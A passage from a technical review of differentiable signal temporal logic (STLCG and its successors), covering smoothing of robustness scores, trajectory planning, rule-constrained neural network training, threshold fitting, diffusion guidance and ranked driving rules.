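If every margin is positive, the first term is larger and the score is positive. If any margin is negative, the product is zero and the second term is larger. The score therefore always has the right sign, and the function is smooth. However, the size of the score can differ from the smallest margin. With c = 0.005, margins of 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 give a score of about 1.16, although the smallest margin is 0.5.

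They argue that the formula solves the critical-sample problem because all the violating samples share the gradient. The formula also divides by the number of samples, which weakens the gradient on long signals. For one violation of 0.1, the derivative is about 0.37 with three samples and about 0.0014 with a thousand.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe give one example, a simulated quadrotor that must fly slower than 5 metres per second until it reaches a charging station. The solver found a path that satisfied the rule in ten iterations and about 16 milliseconds. The method checks the rule at all 41 points used to integrate the motion, not just at the five where the controls are set. This is what they mean by "continuous time", and it depends on a fine enough grid. The points are 0.27 seconds apart, so at its top speed of 10 metres per second the quadrotor would cover 2.7 metres between checks. They don't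 compare the method with earlier smoothing in this example.

Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, do make such a comparison. Their sparsemax maximum gives sample i the gradient weight

pᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − θ)/γ,

where γ controls the smoothing and θ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. For the values 0.5, 0.4 and −1 with γ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and exactly 0. After a constant correction the smoothed maximum is about 0.43, just below the true 0.5.

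They prove that the score never exceeds the exact robustness, and that each minimum or maximum adds an error of less than γ/2, however many samples it covers. They also prove that if k violating samples are worse than all the others by at least Δ, those k samples receive at least min(1, kΔ/γ) of the gradient at that operator. This bound holds no matter how long the robot waits.

Their first test uses a simulated wheeled robot that has to stay out of a red region until it is in a green one. On the starting path, the robot cuts 1.5 centimetres into the red region and then waits 2.3 centimetres outside it. The robot is in the green region throughout the time window in which the "until" may end, so 21 possible end steps tie with the same small violation. Plain logsumexp, the version STLCG offers, adds a bonus for these ties and returns a positive score despite the violation.

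In the table, three of the smoothings are set to the same worst-case error. The generalised mean is a related version by Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, with exponents that keep it close to an exact minimum. The last two columns give the true robustness after the optimiser reduced the control effort, subject to a smoothed score of at least 0 or 0.2.

| Smoothing | Score of the starting path (true value −0.015) | Gradient weight on violating samples, 3 s wait | Same, 130 s wait | Result, at least 0 | Result, at least 0.2 |
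|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logsumexp | +0.024 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.058 | 0.146 |
| Sound logsumexp | −0.076 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.045 | 0.218 |
| Generalised mean | −0.009 | 0.71 | 0.60 | below 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.087 | 0.248 |

With plain logsumexp, the optimiser increased the violation from 1.5 to 5.8 centimetres, even though every smoothed constraint was satisfied. Only sound logsumexp and sparsemax achieved the margin of 0.2.

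Damera and colleagues also simulated a seven-joint arm handing a part to a person, with 16 pairs of pick-up and handover points and tasks of 10 to 40 seconds. With sparsemax, the typical run first satisfied the true rule after one or two updates. With sound logsumexp, it took between 4.5 and 19.5 updates, and longer tasks needed more. The generalised mean was as quick as sparsemax but left almost no safety margin.

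Sparsemax's advantage is smaller when measured by the number of updates until the solver's own smoothed constraint holds. Sparsemax takes 10 to 20 updates, and sound logsumexp takes 12.5 to 29. In 3 of 32 runs at 40 seconds, sparsemax never met that constraint. It is the more pessimistic of the two, so it can reject a workable plan when space is tight. Its gradient is also exactly zero for a sample that is about to become critical, so the gradient gives no advance sign of the change.

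### Local optima

None of these approximations removes local optima. If a path passes just left of an obstacle's centre, the gradient pushes it further left, even when the only way through is on the right. To change sides, the path would first have to go deeper into the obstacle, which lowers the score. The "eventually" operator causes a similar problem with timing, since the gradient mostly moves the robot closer to its goal at the moment when it is already closest.

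*STL-SVPIO* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by improving ten candidate plans at once, each starting as a random sequence of controls. At every iteration, the robustness gradients pull the candidates towards better scores, and similar candidates share their gradients. A second force pushes similar candidates apart so that they don't all end up in the same local optimum. The program returns the best of the ten.

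Their gradient-only baseline is STLCG++ itself, with ordinary gradient descent. On a simple task, in which a point robot has to avoid one circle and reach a square, the results were:

| Method | Iterations | Time | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-SVPIO | 20 | 19 ms | 0.108 |
| STLCG++ | 200 | 927 ms | −0.068 |
| Mixed-integer solver | – | 325 ms | 0.495 |

STLCG++ didn't find a satisfying path, and the older mixed-integer approach was faster and scored the highest of all. The mixed-integer solver did much worse on four harder tasks, where it had ten hours for each:

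- **Button:** one robot stays out of its goal until another has reached a button.
- **Synchronised goals:** several robots reach their own goals within the same short time window.
- **Corridor:** several robots pass through a narrow gap one at a time.
- **Long horizon:** one robot visits every goal in a cluttered space within 600 steps.

The mixed-integer solver succeeded only on the first two tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran the other methods with 100 random seeds per task, after trying 100 to 400 settings for each method. STLCG++ failed on the corridor and long-horizon tasks, and its results varied widely between seeds. Only STL-SVPIO succeeded on all four tasks.

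This is the most direct evidence that STLCG's gradients are not enough for hard planning problems when the search follows a single path. Why STL-SVPIO does better is less clear, because Zheng and colleagues didn't run STLCG++ from ten independent starts and keep the best result. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from having ten candidates and how much from letting them interact. STL-SVPIO also relies on the same gradients, computed with the STLCG++ library.

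*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to control a robot by trial and error. It first chooses a time for each "eventually". For "eventually reach A and eventually reach B", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The task is then a fixed sequence of goals, and the network can earn rewards for progress towards each one. A second network, trained to predict how well an attempt will go, steers the search towards promising times.

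Meng and colleagues tested TGPO in five simulated environments, from simple navigation in a plane to a walking robot with a 29-dimensional state. They report an average improvement of 31.6% in task success rate over the best baseline, so the figure doesn't give the gap between TGPO and a gradient-only planner such as STLCG. TGPO also covers fewer formulas than STLCG, because it leaves out "or" and rules of the form "always eventually", such as a requirement to keep returning to a charger.

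## What does it do for learned models and for rules fitted to data?

A neural network learns to imitate its training examples, noise included, and a developer often knows things about the problem that the examples don't contain. With STLCG, the developer can write some of that knowledge as a rule and add it to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Leung and colleagues use

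L = L₀ + γ · ReLU(−ρ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

L₀ is the ordinary loss, ρ is the robustness of the network's output and γ is a weight. If the output satisfies the rule, the extra term is zero and has no effect on training. Otherwise, the term equals the size of the violation, and backpropagation computes its gradient with respect to the network's weights.

The term penalizes violations but doesn't rule them out. Suppose fitting the data alone would give an output s of 0.55, but the rule requires s to stay below 0.52. With squared error as the ordinary loss, the total is (s − 0.55)² + γ · max(0, s − 0.52). At γ = 0.02 the best value of s is 0.54, which still breaks the rule. Any γ of 0.06 or more moves s only to the threshold, 0.52, which leaves no safety margin. The loss also covers only the inputs used in training, so a network that obeys the rule on all of them may still break it on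 a new one.

### Three small networks

Leung and colleagues trained three networks with this loss, all on small synthetic datasets. They plot the networks' outputs but report no violation rates or repeated runs.

One example was a single-layer network that had to fit a noisy, bump-shaped signal. The rule was "always[1, 2.75] (s > 0.48 and s < 0.52)", which the data violate because of noise. The network learned a curve that broke the rule when trained on the data alone, and one that followed it when trained with the extra term and γ = 2.

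In the second example, the rule supplied information about a period that the data didn't cover. An LSTM, a recurrent neural network designed to retain information over many steps, received ten time steps of a signal and had to predict the next ten. Leung and colleagues assumed they also knew that the signal would later satisfy "eventually always[0, 1] (s > 0.4 and s < 0.6)". During training, they let the network continue its prediction well past the tenth step. The ordinary loss compared the first ten predicted steps with the data, and the robustness term, with γ = 0.1, scored the whole prediction. The trained network predicted the next ten steps well and then settled in the band between 0.4 and 0.6, which the network trained without the rule didn't do. However, the formula is easier to satisfy than it looks, because with STLCG's default padding a prediction passes even if it enters the band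 only at its final step.

The third network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each example into a short code and learns to rebuild the example from it. It can then generate new examples from new codes. The training data were noisy trajectories of three types, and such networks often reproduce only some of the types in their data. Leung and colleagues allowed three possible codes and tied each to its own end value c, which was 0.7, 0.35 or 0. The rule required the trajectory to stay within 0.025 of c from time 7.5 to 9.75. With γ = 4, the network generated all three types. Without the rule, but with the same random seed and settings, it didn't.

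They note that the plain network might have managed it with more training, so the benefit may be faster learning. Also, only one of the two networks received the three end values. An ordinary penalty on the distance from c would have supplied the same information, so this example doesn't show an advantage of temporal logic over a simpler penalty.

### Fitting thresholds

In parametric STL, the gradients adjust the rule to fit the signal, by filling in the numbers that a person has left blank in a template. Leung and colleagues tested this on step responses, which record how a system such as a mass on a spring moves after a sudden change of target. Some systems overshoot and oscillate, while others approach the target slowly. The two templates were:

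- **Final value:** always[50, 100] |s − 1| < ε₁
- **Peak value:** always s < ε₂

For each signal, the best fit is the threshold at which the robustness is zero. If a response peaks at 1.3 and stays within 0.04 of the target between times 50 and 100, then ε₂ is 1.3 and ε₁ is 0.04. These two numbers summarize the signal, and grouping signals with similar pairs can separate oscillating systems from slow ones.

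These thresholds are interpretable because each one completes a sentence in the signal's own units, such as "the response never exceeds 1.3", while a neural network's weights can't be read this way. But a person chose the sentence template, including the target of 1 and the time window, and the fit can't reveal a feature that the template leaves out. Each threshold also depends on one critical sample, so a single noisy spike can set the peak value.

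Leung and colleagues compared two ways of finding the thresholds. Gradient descent started at zero, where the signals violate both formulas, and raised each threshold until the violation disappeared. Binary search repeatedly halved the range of possible values, which works only if increasing the parameter always moves the robustness in the same direction. Both methods found the same thresholds. When signals were searched one at a time, the running time grew in proportion to their number. Processing them as a batch scaled better, and on a GPU the time stayed nearly constant as the batch grew. Recurrent evaluation can handle many signals at once, so the GPU helps here, unlike with a single long signal.

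Neither search was needed here, since ε₂ is the signal's maximum and ε₁ is its largest distance from 1. Leung and colleagues present the test as a way to demonstrate computing speed and don't recommend one method over the other. Gradient descent is more useful for templates whose robustness both rises and falls as a parameter grows, because binary search fails there. For those templates, they suggest starting from many parameter values at once and annealing the smoothing, in the hope that one start reaches the best fit.

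Software can help choose the template. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its own toolbox, which adds differentiable geometry to the kind of temporal logic that STLCG handles. From 30 demonstrations of a robot arm moving an object past three boxes, the program listed candidate rules such as "always right of box 1" and "eventually above box 2". It discarded any rule that a demonstration broke, kept the two rules with the largest margins for each box and each phase of the task, and then fitted a safety margin to each. One fitted rule was that the arm always stays to the right of box 1 while carrying the object, with a margin of 3.31 in a workspace 10 units wide.

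With the rules fixed, each best margin is the lowest robustness among the 30 demonstrations, so this fit doesn't need gradients either. The data included no examples of bad behaviour, so the learned rules describe what the demonstrations have in common, which may include habits that don't matter for safety.

All these rules use quantities that a person can measure. Embedding Temporal Logic, a later project that Leung co-authored, instead uses distances in a neural network's learned representation as predicates, according to CTRL, Leung's laboratory. This extends temporal logic to things that are hard to define by formula, such as what a camera sees, but a threshold on such a distance has no everyday unit. The project uses the logic to monitor robots as they run.

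### Fitting time bounds

STLCG can fit thresholds but not time bounds. In recurrent evaluation, the interval determines how many values the hidden state stores, and a whole number of stored values has no useful derivative. Kapoor and colleagues removed this limit in STLCG++ by giving the mask soft edges:

mask(i) = max(0, σ(c(i − aT)) − σ(c(i − bT)) − ε).

Here i is the time step, T is the signal's length, and a and b are the start and end of the interval as fractions of that length. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, c controls its steepness, and ε is a small tolerance. With T = 20, a = 0.25, b = 0.75 and c = 1, and ignoring ε, the mask is about 0.12 at step 3, 0.5 at step 5 and 0.99 at step 10. Decreasing a slightly raises the values at steps 3 and 5, so the robustness now has a gradient with respect to a. Raising c during the optimisation brings the mask close to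 the usual zeros and ones.

The STLCG paper used gradient descent to find the longest time interval over which "always s > 0" held across a set of noisy signals. Each signal had 20 steps and, apart from the noise, was 1 between the fractions 0.23 and 0.59 of its length and 0 elsewhere. The loss added the average violation to a term that rewarded longer intervals. After 5,000 gradient steps, the interval's bounds had converged to the best solution, which matched the true interval apart from the effect of the noise.

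The search took about 0.6 seconds, at 122 microseconds per step. Trying every interval would also have been easy, since a signal of 20 time steps has only 190 intervals with whole-number bounds, and STLCG++ can score them all at once. The gradients worked in this test, but the problem was too small to show that they are necessary.

Gradients are more useful when the time bounds have to change together with many other variables. In another test, a robot had to stay in a target region during a time window and also reach a goal, and the optimiser adjusted both the robot's motion and the window. The window initially ran from 14% to 82% of the plan, and the optimiser moved it to 37% to 84%, or steps 20 to 43 of 51. This shortened the window from 68% to 47% of the plan, even though the objective rewarded a longer visit. The reward for length had a small weight, so the shorter window worsened the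 objective by only about 0.01, and a later start could still be better overall if it reduced the robot's effort. The robot therefore satisfies a rule that the optimiser has changed, which is acceptable if the window is a preference, but a hard deadline should stay fixed.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained time intervals by gradient descent in *TLINet*, before Kapoor and colleagues, who believed that they were the first to differentiate with respect to the time parameters of STL formulas. TLINet is a neural network that learns a formula to separate desired from undesired signals, including its thresholds, time bounds and operators. For a list of scores r, it computes κ · max(κr), where κ is a switch with the value 1 or −1. With κ = 1 this is the maximum, which gives "eventually" or "or", and with κ = −1 it is the minimum, which gives "always" or "and". The trained network translates back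 into a readable formula. It can't learn "until", and a person still chooses the number and type of layers.

### Guiding diffusion models

A developer can also apply a rule after training. A diffusion model generates a trajectory by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Guidance shifts the trajectory at each step along the gradient of its robustness, so the model can follow a new rule without retraining.

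Kapoor and colleagues used STLCG++ to guide a diffusion model that generated 80-step trajectories. One formula combined two visits with "until", and 52.34% of the trajectories satisfied it. The other combined two visits with "and" and set a time window for the second, and 62.50% satisfied it. With their batch size of 128, these figures correspond to 67 and 80 trajectories. They give no rate for the unguided model, so we can't tell how much the guidance helped. Like the formula in Leung and colleagues' second planning problem, the "until" formula doesn't enforce the order of the visits.

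Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, compared results with and without guidance. They used Leung and colleagues' framework in PyTorch to compute the gradients. They trained their model on nuScenes, a dataset of 5.5 hours of real driving in two cities, and tested it on 100 scenes of 20 seconds each. At every planning step, the program generated several guided trajectories for each car and kept the one that best satisfied the rule.

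Each cell in the table gives the result without guidance and selection, then the result with them. Lower is better for every measure, and the violation measure differs between rules. Realism deviation is the difference between simulated and recorded accelerations and jerks, and a failure is a car that collides or leaves the road.

| Rule | Rule violation | Realism deviation | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
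| Keep to a speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30% → 17% |
| Drive at a set speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 30% → 18% |
| Don't collide | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30% → 27% |
| Don't leave the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30% → 46% |
| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 30% → 39% |

Guidance worked very well for the two speed rules but poorly for staying on the road, where violations hardly fell and failures rose by half. The gradients account for nearly all the improvement on the speed limit. Guidance alone reduced the violation to 0.039, while selection alone reduced it only to 1.327. Zhong and colleagues also added optimisation with the same rules to three existing traffic models. Their own method had the lowest violation for three of the five rules, and one of the modified models did better on the other two, collisions and waypoints.

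A success rate of 50 or 60% is less of a problem if the program can generate several trajectories and check each one. If each trajectory independently had a 52% chance of satisfying the rule, at least one of eight would succeed more than 99% of the time. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for teams of robots. The paper cites STLCG for the differentiability of robustness and STLCG++ as related work, but doesn't name either as the software behind its planner, so it uses the idea but may not use the library.

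Their diffusion planner draws eight candidate plans for the whole team and scores them with exact robustness. It then redraws the plans of robots that still violate their rules, up to 40 times. With 32 simulated cars, at least 84% of runs satisfied every rule without a collision. A mixed-integer planner that handled each car separately averaged 64%, and a gradient-based planner never exceeded 20%. The diffusion planner's routes were about 48% longer than the mixed-integer planner's. It also depends on the older mixed-integer method, which produced its 10,000 training trajectories. On a larger map with 128 cars, only 42% stayed free of collisions, because the exact check covers each car's rule but doesn't guarantee that the cars can carry out their plans safely together.

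### Ranking rules that conflict

When several rules share one loss, someone has to choose their weights, and a poor choice can let comfort outweigh safety. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, derive the weights from a ranking of the rules. They use STLCG to score each rule and compute its gradient. For N rules, with the most important first, a planned path earns the reward

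R = Σ [a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N],

where step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the path satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. With a = 2.01 and three rules, the weights are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0. Satisfying the top rule is therefore worth more than satisfying the other two together. Veer and colleagues prove that a path with a better set of satisfied rules always earns a higher reward, provided that every ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2. They rescale STLCG's scores to fit that range.

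A step function has no useful gradient, so the planner replaces it with a steep sigmoid, and the proof doesn't cover the sigmoid version. At a steepness of 30, the value used in an illustration, a path that satisfies the top rule by only 0.01 gets 57% of that rule's weight, or about 4.7. A path that clearly breaks the top rule but satisfies the other two gets about 6, so the ranking can fail near a threshold.

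The reward also has many local maxima, so the planner first scores 7,776 ready-made manoeuvres and then improves the best one with ten gradient steps. In simulation, a car approaching a stationary vehicle stopped if it was slow enough. If it was too fast to stop, it changed lanes when there was a gap and used the shoulder when the next lane was occupied. Across six scenarios, planning took 0.09 to 0.105 seconds on average and never more than 0.133 seconds. These times come from one run per scenario, and the planner was given the other cars' future movements. Veer and colleagues didn't test the planner without the gradient steps, so the choice among the ready-made manoeuvres may account for much of its success.
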